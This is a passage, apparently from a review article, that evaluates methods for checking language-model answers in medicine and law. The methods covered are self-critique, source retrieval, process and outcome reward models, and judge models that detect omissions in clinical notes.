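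The most encouraging medical result comes from a task in which the model is given the evidence. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. Each model answered, looked for the worst error in its answer, and rewrote the answer if it found one. It then compared the two versions and kept the original if the rewrite looked worse. Accuracy rose significantly for three of the five models, from 76.9% to 85.9% for the weakest of the three and by two points or less for the other two. The rewrite prompt also included a worked example from a similar patient, so the method was not self-critique alone. A model that rereads the summary may notice a drug it missed, but it can't find a fact that is only in another record.

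Wang and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of the instruction from that of new evidence. They first told the model to play devil's advocate on the 746 unanimous answers, and the majority answer did not change on any question. They then fetched documents that might contradict each answer and asked again with a neutral instruction. This overturned 12% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the correct ones. Because there were far more correct answers, this amounted to about 12 wrong answers and 23 correct ones. Replacing the answers automatically would have added more errors than it removed. An overturned answer is still some reason to call in a doctor, because about a third of the overturned answers had been wrong, compared with 13% of all the unanimous ones.

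A model can also get outside feedback while it is still writing. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, built a program that extracts equations from a model's written mathematical reasoning and tests them with computer algebra. If an equation fails, the program deletes everything after it, adds a note that the line is wrong, and lets the model continue from there. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points across three models. The whole gain came from answers where the program found an error.

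A similar program could catch a wrong dose calculation before the model built a treatment plan on it. But it tests each equation separately, without checking it against the question, so it would pass a correct calculation that used the wrong patient's weight. It would have no equation to test in the nitrofurantoin recommendation. None of these self-critique experiments used legal work, but the same limit applies there. A model that rereads its draft without the court's judgment can't detect that the court decided something else.

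### Looking up sources

Language models are unreliable when they cite sources from memory. Manrique and colleagues found that only about half of the legal norms the models cited were correct on the Colombian questions that called for a written answer. The rest were wrong or didn't exist. How well an answer addressed the question had almost no relation to whether it was correct, so readers could not have spotted the errors from the style.

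A tool can look up sources before or after the model answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program fetches passages from guidelines, statutes or judgments before the model answers and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use them and link to them. After the model answers, a checker can split the text into separate claims, fetch passages for each one, and have a model decide whether the passages support the claim.

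The best-known test of legal products that search before answering is Magesh, Surani and colleagues' *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), the source of the 17% to 33% rates mentioned earlier. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, wrote more than 200 open-ended legal questions and registered them in advance so that they could not pick questions after seeing the results. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research about twice as often. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, gave incorrect information 43% of the time. Searching reduced errors, but not enough to support the vendors' claims of "hallucination-free" citations.

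The study counted false statements about the law as hallucinations. It also counted true statements that cited a source which did not support them. Suppose tenants in some state may withhold rent while the heating is broken. A brief that cites the ruling on notice for that rule states the law correctly, but a judge who reads the ruling will find nothing about rent. The lawyer has no authority for the argument and may also be in trouble with the court.

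These rates come from tests of 2024 products on questions that the researchers designed to expose weaknesses. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study seems to have tested older versions. No comparable independent test of the current versions appears to have followed, so a law firm has to rely mostly on vendors' figures and its own trials.

Some tools search only when the model is unsure. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, had models judge each option in a medical multiple-choice question as true, false or unknown. If the model judged any option unknown, the tool looked it up in SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of clinical terms, and the model judged all the options again. The share of questions answered correctly rose from 82.9% to 92.5%. Part of that gain came from replacing "unknown", which counted as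 a wrong answer, with a definite verdict. This design reduces the number of searches, but the tool doesn't search when the model is confidently wrong about every option.

### When the checker searches medical sources

Checking claims after an answer is written has worked much less well on real medical text than on standard tests. The best evidence is *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, September 2026). The study used answers that language models had written to questions about mental health and prenatal care. Clinicians had marked the false parts, and five practising clinicians had double-checked the subset used for detailed analysis. For each claim, the checker fetched ten passages from a collection of 30 million, drawn from research abstracts, a clinical reference work and textbooks. A model then labelled the claim as supported, refuted, lacking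 evidence or ambiguous.

With the best search method and GPT-5.4 as the judge of the evidence, the checker caught 25.6% of the errors that clinicians had found in actual medical answers. The same combination caught 81.4% on SciFact, a standard set of short scientific claims. A vendor that quoted only the SciFact result would therefore greatly overstate how many medical errors the checker catches.

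The obvious improvements did not help:

| Change to the checker | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| None (GPT-5.4, best search method) | 25.6% |
| Much more reasoning by GPT-5.4 | 25.6% |
| Google search instead of the fixed collection | 17.4% |
| Google Scholar instead of the fixed collection | 15.1% |
| Search method trained on medical text | 19.8% |
| Mistral Small 3, an older and smaller model, as judge | 34.9% |
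| Flag every claim not clearly supported | 55.8% |

The percentages imply only about 86 errors in total, so small differences between rows mean little. Mistral had a higher figure, but its reasoning about the evidence was sound for only 64% of claims, compared with 89% for GPT-5.4, and the researchers attribute much of Mistral's success to lucky guesses. Flagging every claim without clear support caught the most errors, but more than half of those flags were unjustified.

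Much of the problem is in the passages the search returns. Even with the best search method, only 14.5% of them were good evidence in every respect the researchers examined, including whether the passage concerned the right kind of patient and whether it took a position on the claim. The right evidence may also be hard to use. An answer might recommend 400 mg of ibuprofen for an adult when the source gives a dose per kilogram of body weight. To compare them, the model has to assume a weight and decide whether the source applies to adults.

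The study is limited to two specialties. Its clinicians marked false statements, so the 25.6% doesn't measure how often the checker would notice something missing.

### Why a real source is not enough

A program that only confirms that a source exists will pass the miscited case, because it never compares the claim with the judgment. Some developers already treat that comparison as a separate task. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, trained a small model on Chinese law, first rewarding it for citing real statutes and then for reaching a conclusion that fits them. The model's score levelled off under the first reward and began to rise again under the second. This suggests that the two abilities are at least partly distinct, although the experiment concerned training rather than checking.

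Even a perfect check of whether sources support each claim will miss an omission. In the kidney example, it would find good support for every reason in the trace. But the answer makes no claim about the patient's kidneys, so the checker would have nothing to look up about them, even with a better library of sources.

A check for omissions has to start from something other than the answer, or the answer will determine what the check looks for. For a prescription, it could list the conditions a guideline sets for the drug and look up each one in the patient's record. For a brief, it could take the client's facts and search for unfavourable decisions without using the draft's citations. Such a check can still fail if the list is incomplete or the search misses a decision.

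## Step checkers trained on mathematics and applied to medicine and law

Voting, self-critique and source look-up mostly rely on general language models that were not trained to find errors. Developers train reward models to do this. Outcome reward models (ORMs) score whole answers, and process reward models (PRMs) score each step. Step scores could show a doctor or lawyer where the reasoning goes wrong, even when the final answer is right. But most PRMs were trained on mathematics, and the best math-trained PRM in the main medical test missed about two-thirds of the errors.

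### How reward models learn what an error is

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have adapted to output a number between 0 and 1. To train an ORM, they collect traces, mark each one according to whether its answer is right, and adjust the model until its scores match the marks. A PRM needs a mark for every step. If $y_i$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and $r_i$ is the PRM's score for that step, training minimizes

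$$L = -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big],$$

which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, used this formula for a medical PRM, and mathematical PRMs use much the same one. The quality of the result depends largely on where the labels come from.

Human labels are the most direct source. The best-known set, PRM800K, contains people's judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions. Such labels are expensive and sometimes wrong. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 80% of the labels in PRM800K are correct.

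Rollouts avoid the expense. A program cuts a trace off after some step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many continuations reach the reference answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the Math-Shepherd version, in which a step's label is the share of continuations that succeed, so six successes out of eight give 0.75. This measures whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, not whether the step is true. Yun and colleagues point out that a sound step in a hard case can get a low label because the model seldom finishes the case correctly. Conversely, a made-up blood result could get a high label if the trace is heading for the right diagnosis.

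The third source is another language model. Zeng and colleagues had a large model look for the first bad step in each of 84,098 traces by a smaller one. The large model could see the reference answer and detailed definitions of good and bad steps. After checking 90 traces by hand, they estimated the large model had labelled about 75% correctly. When they removed both the answer and the definitions, agreement on the traces originally labelled correct fell from 83% to 7%. The test changed two things at once, but it suggests a model can't label steps reliably just by reading them.

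Yun and colleagues also gave their labelling model passages from medical guidelines and literature. They report that its labels matched doctors' judgements better than rollout labels did, and that their training data cost less than $20. Their PRM also receives retrieved passages when in use, so it doesn't have to rely only on what it has memorized.

### From step scores to a decision

Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of a trace scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.96. The average (0.82) and the last score (0.96) both look good, but the minimum is 0.40. Many developers use the minimum because one bad step can ruin an argument however good the rest is. Zeng and colleagues found that the minimum worked better than the average or the last score.

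Developers mostly use these scores to choose among several answers to the same question. Best-of-N takes the answer whose trace has the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of the traces that reach each answer and takes the answer with the highest total. If three traces scoring 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 reach answer A and two scoring 0.9 and 0.8 reach answer B, a plain vote picks A but a weighted vote picks B, by 1.7 to 1.0. A PRM can also guide a search by scoring several possible next steps while the model is still writing.

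A hospital or law firm usually has only one answer and wants to know whether to stop it. A PRM that ranks traces only slightly better than chance may still improve a vote among several answers, yet miss most errors when used to flag errors in a single answer. Most studies report gains in answer accuracy, which are therefore weak evidence of recall.

### Why mathematics came first

Mathematics suits PRMs because solutions come in explicit steps and most problems have a known answer. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that PRM research remains concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct. A checker can test a line of algebra against the previous line, but a medical step usually depends on facts outside the trace. Rollouts don't help with an open-ended treatment plan because the continuations have no single reference answer to reach.

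Some medical tasks have explicit rules. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, trained a model to judge the risk of bias in medical studies, a task for which guidelines set out criteria and a decision path. During training, fixed rules rather than a learned model checked each intermediate step. This raised F1 by up to 6.5% compared with rewarding only the final verdict. The same approach might work for a dosing protocol, but few puzzling cases have explicit rules for checking each step.

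### The medical test

Zheng and colleagues built MedPRMBench to measure which clinical errors a step checker misses. They took questions from seven medical question sets, with step-by-step solutions written by experts or language models. Language models then planted errors of 14 types in these solutions, for example by deleting a safety check, altering a number or inventing a finding. Eighty-six physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the results. The test set has 6,500 questions, each with one correct and one corrupted solution, and 113,910 labelled steps. Two physicians who independently labelled the same steps agreed on 84.7% of them, so some labels are debatable.

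The researchers tried six PRMs trained on mathematics or general reasoning. They kept the three that came close to their published results on mathematics, so that a technical fault would not be mistaken for a failure in medicine. The table compares these three with two medical PRMs, one by Yun and colleagues and one that Zheng and colleagues trained on 6,870 separate questions with the same kinds of planted errors.

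| PRM | Erroneous steps flagged | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 31.7% | 5.5% |
| RLHFlow-Llama3.1-8B-PRM | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| Medical PRM by Yun and colleagues | 83.8% | 60.1% |
| Medical PRM by Zheng and colleagues | 75.7% | 4.8% |

All these figures are for corrupted traces at a threshold of 0.5. The researchers did not try other thresholds for the mathematical PRMs, so nobody knows how far recalibration would improve them. The RLHFlow model flagged erroneous and correct steps at almost the same rate, which suggests that its scores don't distinguish between them. The PRM800K model flagged almost nothing, but it was about 15 times as likely to flag an erroneous step as a correct one, so a threshold that flags more steps might improve it a good deal.

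The best mathematical PRM had slightly more false alarms than Zheng and colleagues' medical PRM but caught less than half as many errors. Changing its threshold to catch more errors would not reduce its false alarms, so recalibration can't make it match the medical PRM, though it might still make it useful.

Training a checker on medicine doesn't guarantee that it will be workable. Yun and colleagues' PRM caught the most errors, but it also flagged three-fifths of the correct steps. At that threshold it would be useless as an alarm on a ward, and a different threshold might or might not fix the problem.

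### What medical training fixes and what it leaves

Zheng and colleagues' PRM did much better on some planted errors than on others:

| Planted error | Steps | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number | 904 | 97.5% |
| Reasonable alternative dismissed | 691 | 96.8% |
| Misleading detail followed | 1,034 | 95.5% |
| Redundant step | 2,880 | 94.6% |
| Circular argument | 1,044 | 91.5% |
| Invented finding | 3,888 | 86.4% |
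| Overconfident claim | 1,411 | 86.3% |
| Possible diagnoses left out | 2,135 | 84.9% |
| Patient's circumstances ignored | 1,264 | 81.0% |
| Time or cause confused | 1,882 | 73.6% |
| Contradiction between steps | 1,764 | 71.3% |
| Missed safety check | 1,900 | 68.8% |
| Wrong medical fact | 7,248 | 67.2% |
| Missing prerequisite | 1,124 | 53.4% |

Missing prerequisites are among the errors the PRM catches least often. One of the researchers' examples is a recommendation for a contrast scan that doesn't mention the need to assess kidney function. A PRM can only score steps that are in the trace, so to catch this error it has to mark down a step that looks correct for what is missing before it. It does better on some other omissions, catching 84.9% of the steps that left out possible diagnoses. Wrong medical facts account for the most misses, roughly 2,400, because they are so common in the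 test.

Training a PRM on examples of a particular error helps it catch that error. The researchers trained two versions on the same number of questions, one with no examples of missed safety checks and one with nearly all of them. The second version caught 20.2 percentage points more of the missed safety checks in the test. But its PRMScore, the average of the F1 scores for finding erroneous steps and for recognizing correct ones, rose by only 0.57 points. The same experiment with missing prerequisites raised recall by 7.4 points and left PRMScore unchanged. A developer who looked only at PRMScore would see little reason to collect either kind of example.

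As recall rose, so did the share of fully correct traces with at least one false alarm, by 1.6 points with the safety examples and 1.3 points with the prerequisite examples. It is unclear whether the safety examples gave the PRM a new signal or mainly pushed scores past the threshold. The AUC on traces with safety errors rose by only 0.002, but it covers all the errors in those traces, so an improvement on one type could easily go unnoticed.

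Physician review of the training data also helped. Without it, recall fell by 6.6 points, and the share of correct traces with a false alarm rose from 2.1% to 5.6%.

Another experiment casts doubt on how much the PRM's verdicts depend on the patient. The researchers replaced each question, including the patient's details, with an unrelated one of similar length, but kept the trace. The PRM's verdict stayed the same on about 97% of all steps and on 92.7% of steps with a missed safety check. Some agreement is reasonable, because a general statement about a drug is true for any patient. But the PRM should often mark one person's treatment plan wrong when it is paired with another person's history. In the kidney example, such a PRM might well give the same verdict for a woman of 81 with failing kidneys and a healthy woman of 30.

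The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. A simple program that saw only the words of a single step, without the question or the other steps, could separate wrong steps from correct ones with an AUC of 0.75, which suggests that the errors left traces in the wording. The PRM also caught fewer errors in solutions written by language models (69.1%) than in those written by experts (81.3%), and a hospital would be checking the language models' solutions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested naturally occurring errors, so the 75.7% figure may be too high for a clinic.

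The PRM added little when it was used to choose among answers rather than to flag errors. With 64 traces per question, weighted voting beat plain voting by 0.2 to 1.1 points in six comparisons, but only one of these gains was statistically significant. Best-of-N did worse than plain voting in five of the six.

Yun and colleagues report a larger improvement. On US medical exam questions, a small fine-tuned model with weighted voting over up to 64 traces scored 79.2%, compared with 70.9% for single answers from Llama-3.1-8B. But Zheng and colleagues found that plain voting alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's score to 75.1% on exam questions from the same source. The setups differ, but around half of the improvement may have been possible without a reward model.

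### Results in law

Zeng and colleagues tested process reward models (PRMs) on multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. PRMs trained on mathematics helped with mathematics and somewhat with physics and chemistry, but hardly at all with law, history or philosophy. With 16 traces per question, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM improved on plain voting by 4.8 points in mathematics and 0.35 points in law.

The researchers then trained a mathematical PRM further on labelled traces from all 14 subjects to create VersaPRM. On law, VersaPRM beat plain voting by 7.9%, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM beat it by 1.3%. A version trained on a mixture of subjects did better than one trained on the same number of mathematics examples, and was even slightly better at mathematics, so the improvement doesn't seem to come merely from seeing the question format.

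The law result is less impressive than it sounds. The test had 145 law questions, so 7.9% is about 11 questions at most. Plain voting over 16 traces got only 36% of the 145 questions right, and most of the answers VersaPRM selected were probably still wrong.

A study from Thomson Reuters is more sceptical. Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks*, tried seven reward models on five sets of multiple-choice legal questions, with answers from three sizes of Llama. Plain voting was hard to beat. The table gives the average improvement over a vote among 16 answers for three of the best setups, by the size of the model that wrote the answers:

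| Reward model and its use | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VersaPRM (8B), best-of-N | +2.9% | +0.2% | +1.6% |
| Thomson Reuters legal ORM (70B), best-of-N | +4.5% | +2.2% | +1.2% |
| Qwen mathematical PRM (72B), guided search | +4.0% | +2.0% | −0.1% |

Legal training helped mainly in large reward models. The company's 8B legal ORM had little advantage over general ones, while the 70B version outperformed them more consistently. The large mathematical PRM nearly matched the 70B legal ORM when the smaller models wrote the answers, although the two were used in different ways. With the strongest Llama, the gains were small for every setup.

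The one exception was a set of questions with 32 answer options, where guided search improved on voting by 12.4% even with the largest Llama. When there are many options, wrong answers can split the vote and leave a less reliable winner. But accuracy on those questions was only around 20%, so the relative gain of 12.4% amounted to roughly two percentage points.

Thomson Reuters sells Westlaw and other legal AI products, and all three researchers worked there. Outsiders can't fully repeat the study because the company restricts access to its legal training data. The researchers' advice to invest in legal reward models suits a company that owns a great deal of legal data. Their main findings are easier to believe because they don't particularly favor the company, since anyone can use plain voting and the mathematical PRM is public.

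Both studies counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions, which don't require citing cases. Neither measured how many legal errors a reward model would flag in a brief.

*LegalReasoner* (2025) describes a step checker for predicting court judgments. It scores each step on whether it fits the facts and legal logic, whether it advances the reasoning towards a judgment, and its potential. The step's final score is the lowest of the three, so a persuasive step that contradicts the facts can't pass on a high average. This works when the input includes the facts of the case. To check a brief, it would also need the judgments the brief cites.

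### Why the training doesn't carry over

The simplest explanation is that mathematical PRMs were never trained on the errors that matter in a clinic. PRMBench, a mathematical benchmark, has nine error types, but none of them covers a missed safety check. The experiment with the safety examples supports this explanation well, because recall changed when the researchers changed the training data.

An imbalance in the labels may add to the problem. Agrawal (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argues that correct steps outnumber incorrect ones so heavily that PRMs learn to reward fluent, plausible text. Even a trace that ends in a wrong answer usually begins with several correct steps. VersaPRM's training data contains 440,217 correct steps and 47,163 incorrect ones, so a PRM that approved every step would agree with about 90% of the labels. Such a bias would hide an omission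 in otherwise fluent medical prose.

PRMs may also respond to formatting. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to choose each next step from five candidates as other models solved mathematical problems. This greatly improved several ordinary mathematical models. It didn't help models that reason at length before answering, and lowered accuracy by up to 14% in relative terms.

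To find out why, the researchers looked inside the PRM. On traces from reasoning models, they could predict its score fairly well from its second layer, probably before it had analyzed much of the content. On ordinary solutions, they could predict the score only from later layers. They also found 50 internal features that were more active on reasoning models' traces, 40 of which responded to things like spacing, punctuation and special characters.

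The researchers picked out features that distinguish two groups of traces on similar mathematics, so differences of style were to be expected. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show that 80% of the PRM's judgement rests on formatting, and it covers only one PRM and no medical or legal text. The loss of accuracy should worry deployers more. If a vendor replaces the model behind a tool, the new traces may look different enough to make a checker that worked well on the old ones less accurate.

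### Scoring steps or whole answers

The last two explanations, noisy labels and long traces, come from a comparison across the same 14 subjects. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained four types of reward model on the same questions. The ordinary ORM and PRM output only scores, while the generative version of each writes out a review before giving a verdict. In mathematics, the ordinary PRM beat the ordinary ORM, as earlier work had found. Across the 14 subjects, the two were about equal, the generative PRM did poorly, and the generative ORM was the most reliable.

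When the researchers reversed some of the step labels in mathematical data to test the effect of bad labels, the ordinary PRM's performance dropped sharply. Bad labels could therefore explain much of its disappointing result on the 14-subject data, where about a quarter of the traces probably have wrong labels. The generative PRM was less affected by bad labels, but its training filter removed many long traces, the kind it would later have to judge. The researchers kept a training review only if all its step verdicts matched the labels, which is less likely for a long trace.

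Length also directly makes PRMs less reliable. Suppose a PRM wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another. If one flag is enough to reject a trace, the PRM will reject 18% of correct traces with 10 steps and 64% of those with 50. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain assumptions, a PRM's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's need not grow at all. In their tests, the PRMs got worse relative to the ORMs as traces got longer.

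Zheng and colleagues' medical PRM is less prone to this, at least on short traces. It raised a false alarm in only 2.0% of fully correct traces, which averaged about eight steps. But at the same rate per step, it would raise at least one false alarm in nearly 40% of correct traces with 200 steps.

Models that reason at length also correct themselves. In a set of mathematical solutions, 15.3% contained a wrong step but still reached the right answer. Process reward models (PRMs) did particularly badly on these, because their training treats everything after the first error as wrong.

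How much this matters depends on what the checker is for. Rejecting a trace that recovered from a mistake is an error if the aim is to pick the best answer, but if the trace will go into a patient's record, the next doctor needs the mistaken step flagged. The trace with the made-up blood test has the right diagnosis, so an ORM trained only on final answers learned to approve traces like it. The researchers make a good case for scoring whole answers when choosing among them, but it doesn't extend to checking a record. They also tested only tasks with checkable answers, which leaves out most treatment plans and briefs.

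Romano and colleagues found the reverse on legal questions, where PRMs did better than ORMs of similar size. However, the reward models they compared came from different developers and were trained on different data. Lee and colleagues controlled for these differences, so their comparison is more reliable, although cleaner step labels might have changed their result.

A single checker may be able to judge both individual steps and final answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that writes out its checks of a trace and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewarded only the prediction, yet the model also became better at judging individual steps. This approach would remove the need for step labels, but it still requires cases with known answers.

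### Evidence that skills can transfer

Some of what a PRM learns carries over to other fields. Zheng and colleagues tested their medical PRM on two mathematical benchmarks without further training, and it beat six of nine mathematical PRMs on each. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, its F1 rose from 10.8 before medical training to 55.3 after. The best mathematical PRM scored 73.1.

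The researchers conclude that transfer works better from medicine to mathematics than the other way round, but the evidence is mixed. The medical PRM caught a respectable 53.1% of errors on ProcessBench. On PRMBench, it caught only 24.7% of erroneous steps, fewer than the 31.7% that the best mathematical PRM caught in medicine. It ranked well on PRMBench largely because the mathematical PRMs scored little better. The researchers also note that their comparison can't separate the effect of medical data from the effect of learning to score steps in general.

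Other attempts at transfer have had modest results. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that training on 20,000 artificial logic examples raised F1 on mathematics from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still very low. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), existing mathematical PRMs did poorly on a planning task that depends heavily on logic. Planning is a formal task like mathematics, so this result makes their poor performance in medicine less surprising.

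The underlying language model seems to matter as much as the training data. Zheng and colleagues gave a similar-sized Llama model the same medical training as the Qwen model. The Llama model got the highest PRMScore of all on medical traces, 87.2, but its F1 on ProcessBench was only 25.2, less than half the Qwen model's. None of its medical results indicated this weakness. A vendor's mathematics score is probably just as poor a predictor of how many missed safety checks its PRM would catch.

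## Judge models and the errors they miss

A judge model needs only a prompt, so a developer can set one up without the labelled traces that reward models require and change it later by editing the prompt. It can also produce a written explanation of its verdict. Fox and colleagues paid about half a cent for a short review of a clinical note. Vendors and hospitals therefore use judges to check far more notes and orders than clinicians could read.

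Developers also use judges to train other models. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, gives the example of a clinical agent that a judge rewards at every turn, partly for safety. If the judge misses a type of error, training won't discourage it.

Judge models are much better at catching false statements than omissions. How much they miss also depends on the information they have, the instructions in the prompt and how much reasoning they can do.

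### How a judge is set up

Fox and colleagues did their study at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI systems, and published the prompt of a judge that Composo uses commercially. The judge receives the transcript of a consultation and the note that an AI scribe wrote from it. Its instructions are to flag invented content, serious misstatements and conclusions that go beyond the transcript, and they list things not to flag, such as paraphrases and standard abbreviations. After five worked examples, the prompt requires a final verdict of yes or no.

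The judge's list of things not to flag includes the line "Omissions are NOT errors." This rule is defensible because a note that recorded everything would be too long to read. But a hospital that sees only the judge's pass rate would not know that the judge has instructions to ignore a missing allergy.

Other judges give a score from 0 to 10 instead of a verdict, and some answer several times so the program can average the scores. Fox and colleagues tested eight combinations of three choices. The judge checked accuracy alone or accuracy and completeness, gave a verdict or a score, and answered once or eight times.

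### What judges miss in clinical notes

To test whether a judge model can detect an omission, researchers need notes that are certain to be missing a known fact. Existing collections pair consultation transcripts with notes written by clinicians, but when Fox and colleagues had language models audit 98 of these notes against their transcripts, the models found material discrepancies in every one. They found an average of about 11 discrepancies per note in one collection and seven in the other.

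They therefore used the transcripts as their standard. A language model listed the facts in each transcript, and the researchers corrected the notes to match. They then made 500 pairs, each with a corrected note and a copy containing one error. The main tests used 495 of these pairs, in which 293 of the errors were omissions and 202 were added or altered content. All the consultations were acted or scripted.

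The main measure is how often the judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its correct twin, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.50 is chance. Across the eight designs, judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The table shows five of the eight, with the rates at which each flagged single notes:

| What the judge checks and how it answers | Pairs: added or altered content | Pairs: omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
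|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, yes/no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy, score, once | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, once | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The last two columns matter more to a hospital, which never has a perfect version of the same note for comparison. Even the best design flagged incomplete notes barely more often than complete ones. Asking the judge for a yes/no verdict on completeness made it flag four times as many incomplete notes, but also more than three times as many complete ones.

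This is likely because an omission leaves no sentence to check, so the judge must start from the transcript and decide which of several dozen facts belong in the note. Doctors may not share this weakness. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed omissions about as often as other errors.

### Attempts to fix the prompt

Changing the instructions given to Composo's own judge changed how often it flagged notes with an omission. As shipped, it flagged 16.4% of them. Deleting the line about omissions lowered the rate to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report clinically important omissions raised it to 25.6%. The added instruction improved detection without increasing false alarms, since all three versions wrongly flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

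Averaging eight answers helped only slightly. The researchers also tried prompt optimisation, in which a program rewrites the prompt, tests each version on examples and keeps those that score better. None of the gains held up on notes the program had not used.

These failures occurred when the judge had to answer without a separate reasoning phase and within 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). One of the optimised prompts told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which it had no room to do. When the researchers ran the same prompt with a larger reasoning budget, it became the best detector in the study. They never repeated the search for better prompts with that budget, so prompt optimisation might work if the judge had room to follow the instructions.

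The choice of model also matters, and the main results come from one GPT model. With an ordinary prompt, a Gemini model whose reasoning could not be fully switched off flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of complete notes. When every score below 10 counted as a flag, the rates rose to 44.9% and 9.6%. The 9.6% false alarm rate is within the 10% limit that Fox and colleagues set for a usable checker, though they warn that this score cutoff may not work on other notes. The result weakens their argument that judges need a different task to detect omissions. But the gap between the two kinds of error remained, at 0.96 for added or altered content and 0.68 for omissions.

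### Checking facts one at a time

Fox and colleagues' other successful method is a pipeline, meaning a series of separate model calls:

1. One model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second removes weak or duplicate facts, which leaves about 38, and grades the severity of losing each one.
3. A judge decides whether each fact is in the note.
4. The program flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

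On a subset of the notes, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of omissions. Flagging notes that contained less than a threshold share of the facts caught 7.6%, with the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate. A single omission is hard to detect with a threshold because losing one fact out of 38 lowers the share by less than three percentage points, and complete notes vary by more than that.

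Asking for a separate verdict on each fact also helped more than supplying the list of facts. When the ordinary judge was given the list but still asked for one overall score, its discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a verdict on each fact, it was 0.79.

The two methods have different strengths:

| | Pipeline | Single call with room to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
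| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Pairs: added or altered content | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

A doctor can act on "the note does not record the clindamycin allergy" in seconds, but with only a low score, the doctor would have to reread the whole note. However, the pipeline is poor at catching false statements, because an invented finding does not remove any real fact from the note. A hospital that used the pipeline would need a second judge to catch false statements.

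Both methods miss most omissions. They do worst when a note leaves a fact out of its main place but mentions it somewhere else. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single call flagged four. Although the fact is still in the note, the remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, so a doctor who looked only at the list of allergies, for instance, could miss one that appears in the plan.

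It is also unclear how much of the single call's performance comes from its instructions. The ordinary prompt discriminated omissions just as well, at 0.67, when given the same reasoning budget. Fox and colleagues did not test whether the ordinary prompt would have an equally useful threshold. The evidence for the pipeline is stronger, because the ordinary judge performed much worse than the pipeline even with the list of facts and extra reasoning.

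The researchers have a commercial interest in these results, since they build evaluation tools for a living and designed the pipeline they recommend. The lead author, a physician, did the clinical validation. On ten notes where the pipeline and the ordinary judge disagreed, he sided with the pipeline every time, without knowing which verdict came from which. No outside clinician has reviewed the judges' verdicts. However, the researchers report poor results for their own company's judge, and they released the prompts, the pairs and nearly all the verdicts. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, a separate study of medical chatbots, also found that judges were close to chance when assessing completeness, so the weakness is probably real.

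### What happens on real notes

Fox and colleagues then applied three of the methods to notes from three commercial scribes without changing the thresholds. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of the notes and found no errors in 174 others.

| | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Notes with no verified error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
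| Single call with room to reason | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both new methods flagged far too many notes, mainly because a real note tends to lack several facts, whereas each test note lacked one. Some flags on notes with no verified error may therefore be justified, which makes the false-alarm rates upper limits.

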